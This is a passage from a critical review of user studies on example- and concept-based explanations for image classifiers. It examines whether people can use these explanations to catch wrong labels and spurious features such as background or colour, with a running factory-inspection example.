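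Of the displays in these experiments, the tree is the closest to a scale from typical to borderline, because each branch leads from the new leaf towards the boundary with another species. But the branches start from the new leaf instead of the prototype, and nobody had to read a position on a scale. It is an open question whether operators would treat a mark near the borderline end as a reason to check the classification, or a mark near the typical end as a reason not to.

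Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which a program tries to recognise what the user is drawing. When the program failed, some users saw normative examples, which were other people's drawings of the same thing. These users felt they understood the program better and thought it more capable. Others saw comparative examples, which were similar drawings of different things. These did not always improve users' opinion of the program, possibly because they exposed its limitations.

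The users knew what they had drawn, so they did not have to detect an error, and the results concern only their impressions of the program. By contrast, an inspector deciding whether to overrule the classifier may need to see exactly the kind of comparative example that makes it look weak.

### Easy to understand, but is it useful?

*CoProNN* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024) tested examples that illustrate concepts instead of classes. The classifier identified five species of wild bee that are easy to confuse. An entomologist suggested three concepts for telling them apart, such as "fuzzy orange" and "smooth shiny dark brown", and an image generator produced pictures of each. To explain a decision, the program searched the concept pictures and some random images for the ten whose activations in the classifier were closest to those of the new bee image. It reported a concept as present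 if about four or more of the ten showed it.

Eighty people each identified ten bees with the classifier's suggestions, and some also saw the explanations. The researchers excluded anyone with fewer than four correct answers, which left 34 people who had seen explanations and 41 who had not.

| | With explanations | Suggestions only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number correct out of 10 | 8.24 | 8.05 |
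| Share of people with at least 8 correct | 79% | 63% |
| Share of wrong suggestions that people accepted | 23.5% | 29.3% |

Chiaburu and colleagues describe the gain in accuracy as a trend, but they also say that the explanations enable people to identify wrong predictions. The study has too little data to support that second claim. Each person saw two wrong suggestions, so the percentages in the last row correspond to 16 acceptances out of 68 and 24 out of 82, and the difference could easily be chance. Eight of the ten suggestions were correct, so a person who always copied the classifier would have scored 8, almost the same as either group.

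The test was hard because the researchers chose wrong suggestions whose explanations also fitted the wrong species. A person could catch the error only by seeing that the bee did not match the explanation.

People's opinions of the explanations were much more positive. Of the 34 people, 59% said they had needed no support to understand the explanations, 62% said the explanations helped them understand causes, and about two-thirds thought most people would learn to understand them quickly.

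### Do people compare the right features?

The main objection to examples is that people and classifiers may use different features to compare images. A neural network usually measures the similarity between two images as the distance between their activations, which an inspector can't see. The inspector might think the program matched two cracks by their jagged edges when it actually matched the lighting, and so believe the label was better founded than it was. Or the inspector might not see what the images have in common and reject a correct label.

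Some evidence suggests that people often don't see the match between typical examples, or prototypes, and the images they are meant to explain. In *PiPS* (2026), 26 people rated their visual similarity at 3.15 out of 5, barely above the neutral midpoint. *DisParQ* (2026) compared three methods that explain images by their parts. On a varied collection of images, people gave all three similarly low ratings for showing a consistent part.

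Professionals have the same difficulty. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images. The clinicians worked first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation that matched highlighted regions of the new image to regions of training images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation, but the second improvement was not statistically significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days.

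With the explanations, six clinicians estimated age more accurately, by up to 7.1 days, and four less accurately, by up to 4.6 days. One complained that the highlighted regions "often bore no relationship to the test image" and that the model was using an area that nobody could analyse by eye. Sonographers normally estimate age by measuring structures such as the head, so even experts in ultrasound may not be trained to compare images in this way. An inspector who works with gauges may also lack this training.

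One reply to the objection is that the features the classifier used may not matter for judging whether a label is right. The leaf experiment supports this, because people made much better decisions with the photographs, which showed details the classifier never had, than with the charts of the classifier's own measurements. They could check the label independently using different evidence, which is useful for catching errors. The comparison somewhat favored the photographs, because Yang and colleagues had hidden the names of the measurements in the charts. The reply also applies only to readers who can tell which differences matter, and a person who catches an error this way still doesn't know why the classifier made it or when it will happen again.

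Designers can also try to show what the classifier compared. In both digit experiments, the nearest cases came from a method that weights features by their contribution to the network's decision, but participants saw whole digits without those weights. The ultrasound explanations did mark the compared regions, but several clinicians found them confusing. A classifier built on named properties, like the Airbus one, has an advantage because its display can show that two tools match in shape but not in use.

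People can also test the similarity themselves. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh, Lewis and colleagues combine nearest cases with an editor that lets the user change a heart trace and see how the output changes. An inspector with a similar tool could brighten the photograph of the scratch and see whether the label "crack" disappears. If it did, that would show a reliance on lighting, which no set of examples could prove. Editing takes time, though, so it suits an engineer investigating repeated errors better than an inspector with a few seconds per part.

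## Can people recognise the concepts and predict the classifier from them?

An inspector given a list of named concepts doesn't have to guess which features of two cracks the classifier matched, but still has to find those concepts in the photograph and use them to predict the classifier's output. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested both steps with their 125 online workers, using a classifier that recognises scenes.

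### Ticking concepts and adding them up

The workers first learned from an example how the explanations work. The score for "golf course" starts at 3.71. Grass adds 2.61, sky 1.85 and a person 1.03, while a building subtracts 1.94, a wall 1.75 and a road 0.87. A photograph with only grass and sky therefore scores 8.17. A second photograph, with a building, a road, a person and the sky, scored 3.78 for "golf course" and 5.83 for "street", so "street" was the better guess at the classifier's output.

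For each test photograph, the workers were given a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked every one they could see in the photograph. As they ticked, the web page recalculated the scores of four scenes, labelled with letters instead of names. The workers then chose the scene they thought the classifier had predicted. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example photographs for each scene. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

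| Explanation | Workers | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Output predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 s | 71.7% ± 27.7 | 64.8% ± 23.9 |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 s | 61.0% ± 28.5 | 63.2% ± 26.9 |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 s | 56.8% ± 24.9 | 63.6% ± 22.2 |
| Examples | 25 | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% ± 30.2 |

"Concepts recognised" is the share of the concepts in the photograph that the worker ticked. Wrong ticks don't lower the score, so a worker who ticked every box would score 100%.

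For the three concept groups, the share of correct predictions in the last column is based on the concepts workers ticked, not on their own final answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated which scene each worker's ticks gave the highest score and counted that scene as the worker's prediction. A worker who ticked accurately but had no idea what the weights meant would do well. The example group had nothing to tick, so its figure presumably comes from the workers' own choices. The 64.8% and the 60.0% therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

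Even if they were, a difference of 4.8 percentage points between two groups of 25 would show very little. If the standard deviations describe variation between workers, as seems likely, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 points worse with concepts to about 20 points better. An experiment would need roughly 500 workers per group to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of this size. This experiment therefore seems too small to support Ramaswamy and colleagues' conclusion that concepts offer "little to no advantage" over examples.

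The conditions also favoured the concepts. Workers chose from four scenes instead of the classifier's 365, and saw only photographs for which the explanation gave the same answer as the classifier. A worker whose ticks matched the dataset's labels would have scored 100%. So the 35% of predictions that were wrong with eight concepts all came from differences between the ticks and the labels, and in some cases the labels may have been wrong.

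People predicted the classifier almost as well when recognition fell by 15 points, probably because long lists include many concepts that barely matter. In the explanation of the bedroom photograph, bed has a weight of 4.2, but 23 of the 37 concepts have weights between -0.5 and 0.5. Overlooking one of these, such as a flower or a telephone, would rarely change the answer.

### How long should the list be?

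After the main task, the workers chose how many concepts they would like an explanation to have. A chart showed them that longer explanations gave the same answer as the classifier more often, with the rate for each length. Of the workers, 28% chose eight concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64, which leaves about 12% for the shortest option, four.

On this basis, Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32 concepts. They found existing methods using between 112 and 1,197, but nearly three-quarters of the workers chose 16 or fewer. The workers' choices also depended on the chart. If four concepts had been enough to match the classifier almost every time, more people would probably have chosen four.

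Even eight concepts may be too many for an inspector with a few seconds per part. The workers took 17 seconds for eight, but they spent much of that time ticking boxes. An inspector could also check only the two or three concepts with the largest weights. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that developers looking for faults in a classifier might accept longer lists. They did not test whether list length affects how many wrong decisions people catch.

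### Concepts that a program found

Concepts that a program finds by itself have no names, so participants cannot tick them on a list. Experimenters can instead test whether people see what a set of concept images has in common. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues did this with 41 online participants in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*. Their method cuts photographs into segments, such as a wheel or an ear, and groups the segments that the network represents similarly. They compared it with two older methods, ACE and MCD. ACE also groups segments, but distorts them by resizing them and filling in the surroundings. MCD uses the network's coarse grid, so its concepts tend to appear as blocky regions.

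As in the *ConEx* test described earlier, participants matched a highlighted region to one of five sets of concept images and named the sets they recognised. All five sets came from the same class, such as five concepts for a police van. Participants could choose up to three sets if they were unsure, or none.

Grobrügge and colleagues compared the descriptions by converting each word into a vector, a list of numbers that a program had learned from how people use the word in text. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and around 0 if the words are unrelated. Different people's descriptions of one concept should be similar, and descriptions of different concepts from the same class should not be.

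In the *ConEx* test, 58 participants judged concepts from that paper's own new method and from the same two older ones.

| Study | Method | Matched correctly | Called recognisable | Similarity of descriptions, same concept | Similarity of descriptions, different concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grobrügge and colleagues | New method | 70.2% | 67.1% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| | ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% | 0.39 | 0.29 |
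| | MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| *ConEx* | New method | 72.1% | 70.5% | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| | ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| | MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The results for MCD show why both matching and recognition are worth measuring. In the first study, participants called half of its concepts recognisable but matched only 31% correctly, compared with 20% expected from a single random pick. Grobrügge and colleagues found that the concepts were clear enough individually but looked almost alike. When they counted a concept as recognisable only if the participant's description of it was not used for any other set in the question, the share for MCD fell from 50% to 38%, and the share for their own method from 67% to 61%. An inspector might similarly call each of three concepts "edge" without knowing which edge had influenced the classifier's decision.

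Participants matched 43% of ACE's concepts in one study and 58% in the other, on nearly identical questions. The two studies used different classes and different people, which may be enough to explain the gap. Any single percentage is therefore hard to interpret, and a plant couldn't treat 70% as a pass mark. It could still use the test to compare two methods on its own photographs.

Some of the statistics in *ConEx* are also hard to reconcile. The 24-point gap in matching between ACE and MCD is less statistically significant (p = 0.028) than the 14-point gap between the new method and ACE (p < 0.001), even though every participant answered questions about all three. The averages may be correct, but readers shouldn't rely much on the p-values.

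The new method in *ConEx* uses a language model to list attributes of each class, such as "floppy ears", and then a segmentation program to look for them in the photographs. Because these concepts begin as words, people will find them easier to name, but participants still did not recognise about three in ten.

### Agreeing on the wrong name

Suppose the concept images for the drill are five snippets of pistol-grip tools, all orange. Everyone who sees them writes "grip", and people easily match a new orange grip to the set. The concept gets the top score on every measure in the table, but the network may be responding to the colour.

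These measures compare people's answers with each other or with the program's grouping of images, so they can't detect the mistake. To test whether the name predicts what the network does, an experimenter would need images that separate the two possibilities, such as a grey grip and an orange hammer. If the concept is strong in the hammer and weak in the grip, "grip" is the wrong name.

The similarity score for descriptions could also hide important disagreements. Word vectors reflect how people use words, so "crack" and "scratch" will probably count as similar because both appear in descriptions of damage. If one inspector thought a concept showed a crack and another thought it showed a scratch, they could appear to agree, even though the difference decides whether a casting is scrapped.

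Concepts that people label in advance can have the same problem. Workers who tick "bed" agree with whoever labelled the photograph, but their agreement doesn't show that the classifier detects beds. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that many labelled concepts are harder for a network to learn than the scenes they are supposed to explain.

Highlighting the pixels that a concept responded to can help people name the concept correctly. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built a classifier whose score for each class is exactly the sum of its concepts' contributions. Each concept's strength is the sum of contributions from individual pixels, so highlighting those pixels shows what the concept responded to in that image. They asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable each concept was, from 1 to 5, based on the ten images that activated it most. Some volunteers saw a given concept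 with the highlighting and others saw it without.

Highlighting raised the ratings, by about half a point on average for concepts from early in the network, which tend to be simple patterns. One of the largest gains, 3 points, was for a concept that responded to the background. Without the highlighting, people had presumably looked for something the objects in the ten photographs had in common.

The average gain may be exaggerated, because the published chart covers concepts that had averaged 2.5 or less without highlighting, and a second group of people would tend to rate such concepts a little higher anyway. The volunteers also did not have to name the concepts, so someone who was confidently wrong could still give a high rating. Highlighting wouldn't show whether the orange grips concept is the grip or the colour, because both are in the same place.

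### Language models as raters

Tests with people are slow and expensive, and a program that searches for understandable concepts may need to check thousands of candidates. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) used language models instead of people to check the concepts while training classifiers of reviews, news and other texts.

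For each concept, GPT-4o received the ten texts that activated it most, with the activation of each word, and wrote a short summary of what the concept meant. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then used the summary to highlight the relevant words in other texts. A concept was scored as more comprehensible the closer this highlighting was to the classifier's actual activations. Sun and colleagues fed this score back into training, giving more weight to the concepts that mattered most to the classifier, and pushed concepts that GPT-4o labelled meaningless towards zero.

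Unlike the naming tests, this procedure checks the name against what the classifier does on further texts. If GPT-4o had summarised a concept as "grip" when the classifier responded to "orange", the highlighting would have missed the activations in texts where "orange" appeared without "grip". But the further texts also activate the concept strongly, so the check cannot reveal texts that fit the summary but leave the concept inactive.

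Sun and colleagues tested whether the models judge as people do by asking 42 people how much they agreed with the summaries and 21 people how much they agreed with the highlighting. On a scale from 1 to 5, the averages for the seven collections of texts ranged from 4.14 to 4.63 for summaries and from 4.18 to 4.62 for highlighting. They conclude that language models closely match human judgement.

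That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The participants saw the model's answer and said whether they agreed with it, which is much easier than producing an answer. People also tend to go along with a reasonable suggestion, and the study included no deliberately wrong summaries to show how readily participants would agree with anything plausible. The ratings of the highlighting covered only concepts that the language model had already judged meaningful. Newer language models may write better summaries than GPT-4o did, but a better test would have people name the concepts first and then compare their names with the model's.

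There is some indirect evidence that the feedback produced concepts that suit people. In another test, participants saw four highlighted texts and picked the one that did not share the others' concept. With the new method's concepts, they were right 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the collection, compared with 25% for guessing. They did better than with three rival methods on every collection, although the lead was less than two percentage points on two of them. But the feedback was not the only difference between the new method and its rivals. When Sun and colleagues removed only the language model's feedback, they compared the results using automatic measures, at least one of which again used a language model as the judge.

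Parchami-Araghi and colleagues have better evidence of agreement between volunteers and an automated stand-in that judges images. They used the vision model DINOv2 to compare the highlighted parts of the images for each concept, and gave the concept a high score if those parts were much more alike than randomly highlighted ones. The volunteers had rated the concepts independently of this score. The correlation between a volunteer's ranking of the concepts and the ranking by score, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, was positive for all 38 volunteers, above 0.4 for 33 and above 0.7 for 20.

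So an automatic score can roughly predict which concepts people will rate as interpretable. That would be enough to discard the least promising concepts before a test with operators. This result doesn't show that the score predicts whether people can name a concept correctly or use it, and the volunteers did not rate the kinds of defect that only an experienced inspector would recognise.

### Predicting with the answer almost in view

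Sun and colleagues also ran a forward simulation test, and their results look far better than those of Ramaswamy and colleagues. Participants first classified 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles without help. They then saw an explanation for each text and predicted the classifier's output. With the new method's explanations, accuracy rose from 81% to 98% for the beer reviews and from 71% to 87% for the news articles.

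Ramaswamy and colleagues' workers had to find the concepts in the photograph themselves, whereas Sun and colleagues' participants saw how much each concept had contributed to each class, in a form simplified for non-experts. The classifier picks the class with the highest total, so a person could largely read the answer off the display without understanding the concepts. These participants had also seen each text once before.

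If that is what happened, explanations of different quality should give similar results, and for the beer reviews most did. Two of the three rival methods reached 97% and 95%, compared with 98% for the new method. Three people judged each of the 20 reviews, so the differences are one and two answers out of 60, which is a reason to doubt that the 98% reflects an especially good grasp of the concepts.

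A harder test is whether people can predict new decisions after studying explanations of old ones. Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *I-CEE*, treated explanation as teaching users to make such predictions. The user first labels some images. From these labels, the program estimates how well the user applies each of the classifier's concepts, as a number between 0 and 1. For instance, a user who goes by colour alone will put red cubes and red cylinders in the same class when the classifier separates them by shape. The program then picks training images where it predicts that this user will disagree with the classifier, and shows them with the classifier's label and a heatmap.

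Rong and colleagues first tested this on simulated users. In one of these trials, the simulated users followed the same model that the program uses to choose its examples, so success was expected. They then tested it with 100 people, who predicted the classifier's decisions significantly better with the program's examples than with examples chosen by an earlier method that treats all users alike.

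The users never see the concepts, so the experiment doesn't show that people understand them. It does suggest that the best explanation depends on which features a person already uses. An inspector who judges cracks by their edges and a newcomer who judges them by their darkness would disagree with the classifier on different castings, so they would need to see different examples.

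## Do people notice when the concepts show that the classifier relies on the wrong thing?

Suppose most of the cracked castings in a classifier's training photographs lay on a blue conveyor, and most of the sound ones on a grey conveyor. The classifier may learn to use blue as a sign of cracks, just as the imagined drill classifier relied on orange casings. Researchers call such a feature spurious because it accompanies the class in the training data but has no real connection to it. Explanations are supposed to help people catch spurious features early.

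### Peeky and Stretchy

An experimenter needs a classifier with known flaws to test whether people notice a spurious feature. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) built one that distinguishes two animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which they invented so that participants would have no prior knowledge of them. Each animal consists of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is always extended. The other pair sits further in on Peeky and further out on Stretchy. The program that draws the animals can also vary their colour, posture, block shape (from cubes to spheres) and background colour.

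Sixt and colleagues built two biases into their data. For a narrow range of leg positions, an animal could equally well be a Peeky or a Stretchy. Within that range, they made Peekies more often blue and Stretchies more often red, so a classifier could gain accuracy by using colour. Outside that range, they gave most Peekies cubic blocks and most Stretchies round ones. Block shape didn't help with the ambiguous animals, so using it would improve accuracy less. Background and posture were unrelated to the class.

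A classifier may not use a bias that is present in its training images. Sixt and colleagues therefore changed one property of an image at a time and measured the effect on the classifier's output. They counted how often the predicted class flipped and calculated R², the share of the variation in the output that a straight-line relationship with the property explains. An R² near 0 means that changing the property moves the output in no consistent direction.

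| Property | Class flipped | R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.93 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.31 |
| Posture (bending) | 3.6% | 0.00 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.01 |

On this basis, the first three properties counted as relevant to the classifier and the other two as irrelevant. Shape is borderline because changing it flipped the class barely more often than bending the animal did.

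The main experiment had 240 online participants, all with an academic degree. Each saw one of three displays, with the same number of images in each:

- a plain grid of 50 animals in five columns, running from those the classifier was very certain were Peekies to those it was very certain were Stretchies
- counterfactuals, in which each row showed one animal changing gradually so that the classifier's output moved from one class towards the other
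- five concepts that a program had found in the network's activations, each conveyed by example images with the matching region highlighted

Participants then said whether each property was relevant to the classifier and earned 40 pence for every correct answer. Sixt and colleagues excluded people whose written reasons showed they had copied and pasted or badly misunderstood the task, which left 192 participants.

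| Property (correct answer) | Grid (71 people) | Counterfactuals (62) | Concepts (59) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leg position (relevant) | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

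People did far better with the grid than with concepts, even though the grid contains no explanation beyond the classifier's output. The overall difference between the grid and the counterfactuals was not statistically significant.

A score of 32% is lower than people would get by tossing a coin (50%) or by answering "irrelevant" every time (40%). With the concepts, 81% of people thought the classifier used the background, which it barely did, and only 46% thought it used the legs, which it used most. So the concepts misled people rather than just failing to inform them.

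### Why the concepts failed

Judging by the participants' written reasons, one cause was that many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently. One person wrote that if the legs mattered, only the legs and spine should be highlighted, but "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". Highlighting can't separate colour from block shape because they occupy the same pixels, as do a drill's grip and its orange colour. Sixt and colleagues had predicted this problem and designed the animals partly to provoke it. This made the test hard for concepts, but still fair for industry, where the colour and outline of a crack also occupy the same pixels.

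Overlap is a weaker explanation for why people chose the background. The highlighting may have spilled over the edges of the animals, because the concepts came from a layer of the network that divides the image into only 8 × 8 squares. The concepts were also only weakly related to the classifier's output. The program extracted ten and kept the five that correlated most with the output, but those correlations were only 0.21 to 0.34. Someone who understood all five perfectly would still have known little about how the classifier decides. The experiment therefore shows that people can't find biases with these concepts, but it doesn't show how they would do with better ones.

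The other two displays had weaknesses too. With the grid, only 59% of people found the colour bias, and many who missed it had looked for a rule without exceptions. One participant argued that colour couldn't matter because there were blue animals of both kinds. An inspector could make the same mistake by seeing one sound casting on the blue conveyor and deciding that the classifier ignores conveyors.

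The counterfactuals revealed the colour bias to more people, but they also changed the background slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the background shifted by 0.045 on average and the leg position by 0.66. Of the 21 people who mentioned the background change, 12 concluded that the classifier used the background.

### Railway scenes with the wrong details

Müller asked the related question of whether concept images help people tell a classifier that has usefully generalised from one that has misunderstood the scene. The 33 participants saw photographs of people near railway tracks, which a classifier had supposedly labelled "dangerous" or "not dangerous". Each photograph came with five snippets from other photographs, supposedly showing what the classifier had seen. There was no real classifier. Müller chose the snippets by hand to control exactly how they differed from the photograph. Participants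 rated how well the classifier had done its job, from 0 to 100.

| Type of concept images | Snippets for a photograph of someone walking on the tracks | Average rating for the type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalised action | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation to the tracks | People walking on, beside, across or away from tracks | 39.9 |
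| Irrelevant | People in similar clothing | 31.9 |

Müller expected the generalised snippets to score as well as the precise ones, because a classifier that has learned the idea of "a person on the tracks" should also recognise danger when the person is sitting or kneeling. But participants rated the generalised snippets eight points lower than the precise ones, and about the same as snippets that all showed one wrong action.

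Some participants may not have noticed the actions. Only 37% of participants' short descriptions of the generalised snippets mentioned what the people were doing, while 94% mentioned where the people were in relation to the tracks. Others noticed the variety and disliked it, often complaining that the snippets were too mixed or not close enough to the photograph. Nobody complained that they were too close.

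A participant who marked the classifier down for ignoring the difference between walking and standing may not have been mistaken. What a person is doing affects the danger, and Müller notes that train drivers habitually pay attention to it.

The low ratings in the last two rows are more encouraging, because they show that people do react when the concept images leave out something they consider essential, such as the tracks. However, their ratings depended even more on whether they agreed with the decision. When they agreed, they gave the irrelevant snippets 44 points on average for "dangerous" and 51 for "not dangerous". When they disagreed, they gave the precise snippets only 41 and 33. The instructions allowed them to weigh the decision and the concepts as they liked, so this wasn't an error, but it means that a classifier can get a higher rating for a correct decision based on irrelevant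 concepts than for a wrong decision based on relevant ones.

### Repeated backgrounds

In the casting example, the classifier's concept images would show many cracks, all on blue conveyors. The cracks belong there, but the recurring blue conveyor is a warning sign. Müller and Klausing tested this kind of case in *When more precision is worse*, again with railway scenes, hand-picked concept images and no real classifier.

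The 59 participants each rated 128 explanations. Each of four features in the concept images matched the classified photograph either in all five images ("same") or in only two or three of them ("varied"). Three of the features were relevant to danger: the person's distance from the tracks, direction and action. The fourth, the background, was not relevant because the photographs came from a railway testing facility where the surroundings differed only superficially.

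| Feature | Rating when the same | Rating when varied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants rated the classifier higher when it kept the relevant features, and distance had the largest effect. Participants looking for spurious features should have preferred varied backgrounds, since five identical backgrounds suggest that the classifier uses the background. Instead, ratings were 1.4 points higher for identical backgrounds, though the difference was not statistically significant. Only 5 people rated varied backgrounds at least 5 points higher, while 14 preferred identical backgrounds by that margin and 40 showed no clear preference. All of them had seen the warning in the instructions about concept images that are too similar to the photograph.

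When the distance from the tracks varied, people even gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. A classifier that ignores distance and relies on scenery has learned the kind of shortcut that explanations are meant to expose. The effect was fairly small, and Müller and Klausing tested many combinations of features, so the result needs to be replicated.

They suggest that participants answered an easier question than the one intended. People may have checked whether the images showed what matters for danger and ignored everything else, instead of working out what the classifier had used. This would also explain why people objected to missing tracks in the first railway experiment.

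The ratings don't directly show what people noticed, though. Participants rated how well the classifier had done its job, but nobody asked them whether it used the background. A person could notice the repetition and not mind it. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people called a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so they asked participants about each property instead.

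The design also gave participants no consistent flaw to find. The background was the same in half the trials and varied in the other half, in random order, so the supposed classifier seemed to use the background in some trials and ignore it in others. If a real casting classifier relied on the conveyor, its concept images would show blue conveyors day after day, and an inspector might eventually become suspicious. But real repetition is usually less obvious than an identical background. Müller and Klausing give the example of concept images that all happen to show sunny weather.

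Neither railway experiment included railway staff. Staff might spot a wrong feature sooner because they know which features should matter, or they might concentrate so hard on the relevant features that they overlook the scenery.

### Experiments in which people found the flaw

Müller and Klausing cite several experiments as evidence that concepts can help people detect biases. One of them, reported in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), tested heatmaps rather than concepts. But its design is useful, and a later experiment applied it to concepts.

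Colin and colleagues used a classifier that was meant to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and an explanation of each. They then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without explanations, and repeated this twice with further photographs. Half the answers they saw were wrong, so to do well they had to work out what the classifier used rather than recognize the animals themselves.

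In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) ran the same test with concept images. Their method, also called CRAFT, finds concepts much as ICE does, but it looks for them in small crops of the photographs and uses those crops as the concept images. It can also mark where each concept appears in a photograph. They compared it with ACE, the older method that groups segments of photographs.

| Explanation | Correct predictions, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
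| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Best heatmap (Grad-CAM) | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |
| ACE concept images | 68.8% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| CRAFT concept images | 82.4% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| CRAFT concept images with their locations | 90.6% | 97.3% | 95.5% |

With the full CRAFT explanation, people predicted the biased classifier's decisions almost perfectly. ACE, another concept-based method, helped much less. CRAFT also helped less when it didn't show where the concepts were, and was then only slightly better than the best heatmap.

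The benefit disappeared when the classifier had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes. People who saw the full CRAFT explanations were right 49% to 57% of the time, compared with 59% to 62% for people who saw none. Colin and colleagues had found that heatmaps didn't help with the foxes either, and suggested that the important regions look too similar in the two species. Concept images didn't solve this problem, although they were meant to by showing what the classifier detected as well as where. Distinguishing a crack from a scratch is probably more like the fox task than like distinguishing snow from grass.

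Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, tested a more conspicuous flaw. They trained two classifiers, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the image. Their method traces the classifier's output back through the network one concept at a time and gives each concept its own heatmap and example images. Twenty-five online workers per explanation type looked at explanations for images with the border and said whether the border had affected the decision.

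Workers who saw the concept explanations gave the right answer 89% of the time when the border had mattered and 73% when it hadn't. Those who saw Grad-CAM, the best of the four heatmap methods, were right 75% and 53% of the time. Yet the workers rated the concept explanations as the least clear of all. Those who saw the worst heatmaps performed close to chance and were the most confident.

The question named the border, so these workers only had to confirm or reject a suspicion, while a plant engineer would have much more to discover. Even then, they raised false alarms about 27% of the time. If an engineer with the same success rates checked ten suspected features and the classifier used only one, they would probably confirm that one but also wrongly flag two or three others. Achtibat and colleagues didn't include a group that saw only the classifier's outputs, so it is unclear whether a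 plain grid would have worked as well.

### Does it help to know what to look for?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much noticing a classifier's reliance on a spurious signal depends on already suspecting it. They trained some classifiers to rely on a planted signal, such as a text tag in the image. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told one group about possible spurious signals but not the other.

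Without the warning, people did not clearly reject the flawed classifier, whichever explanation they saw. Warned people rejected it only when they saw concept scores from TCAV, the method in which the user supplies images of each concept to test. The warned people who saw these scores gave a median rating of 2, compared with 4 among those who saw no explanation.

The warning may have worked partly by making people more suspicious in general. With concept scores, people who weren't warned gave the flawed classifier a median rating of 3 and the sound one a median of 4. Warned people rated both classifiers one point lower, at 2 and 3, so the gap between the two was the same but the flawed classifier's median fell below the midpoint.

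TCAV also requires users to suspect the problem beforehand for a technical reason: it tests only the concepts they think of. In a separate analysis without participants, Adebayo and colleagues found that the scores for ordinary concepts were similar whether or not the classifier relied on a planted signal. An engineer who tested "dark line" and "jagged edge" on the casting classifier might therefore find nothing wrong, because the problem would show only in a test for "blue conveyor". In the analysis, even testing for the planted signal itself did not reliably detect it when the signal was a blurred background.

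A program that finds concepts automatically doesn't require people to suspect a flaw beforehand, but it may miss the flaw. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step that ACE uses, it separated the text tag from the rest of the image in only 25% of cases and was ineffective for the blur and a striped pattern.

### Are isolated flaws easier to see?

Müller and Klausing explain the conflicting results differently. They argue that the concept images in the successful experiments could show the flaw by itself, like a watermark cut out of an X-ray, whereas in the railway scenes people had to infer it from a background that recurred around other, relevant things. The experiments above allow a rough check of both explanations.

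| Experiment | Flaw | Did people know what to look for? | Did the concepts isolate it? | Did people find it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Achtibat and colleagues | Black border | Yes | Probably | Usually |
| Fel and colleagues | Snow or grass | No | Probably, in crops | Almost always |
| Sixt and colleagues | Animal's colour | They were asked about it by name | No | Seldom |
| *When more precision is worse* | Repeated background | They had a general warning | No | Few ratings suggest it |

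Isolation fits the results in all four rows. Knowing what to look for doesn't, because participants in the husky experiment succeeded even though they had to work out the rule for themselves, while participants in the Peeky experiment failed with a list of properties in front of them. The husky result also shows that backgrounds are not especially hard to notice when people can see a piece of background separately.

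The grid of Peekies and Stretchies showed whole animals without isolating any part of them, yet 93% of people found the shape bias. They could compare the two ends of the grid and see cubes at one end and spheres at the other. The railway participants saw five images from one side only and had nothing to compare them with. A contrast between classes may therefore help people notice what is wrong, as a crop does. In the experiment with leaves, people caught errors by seeing other species beside the predicted one.

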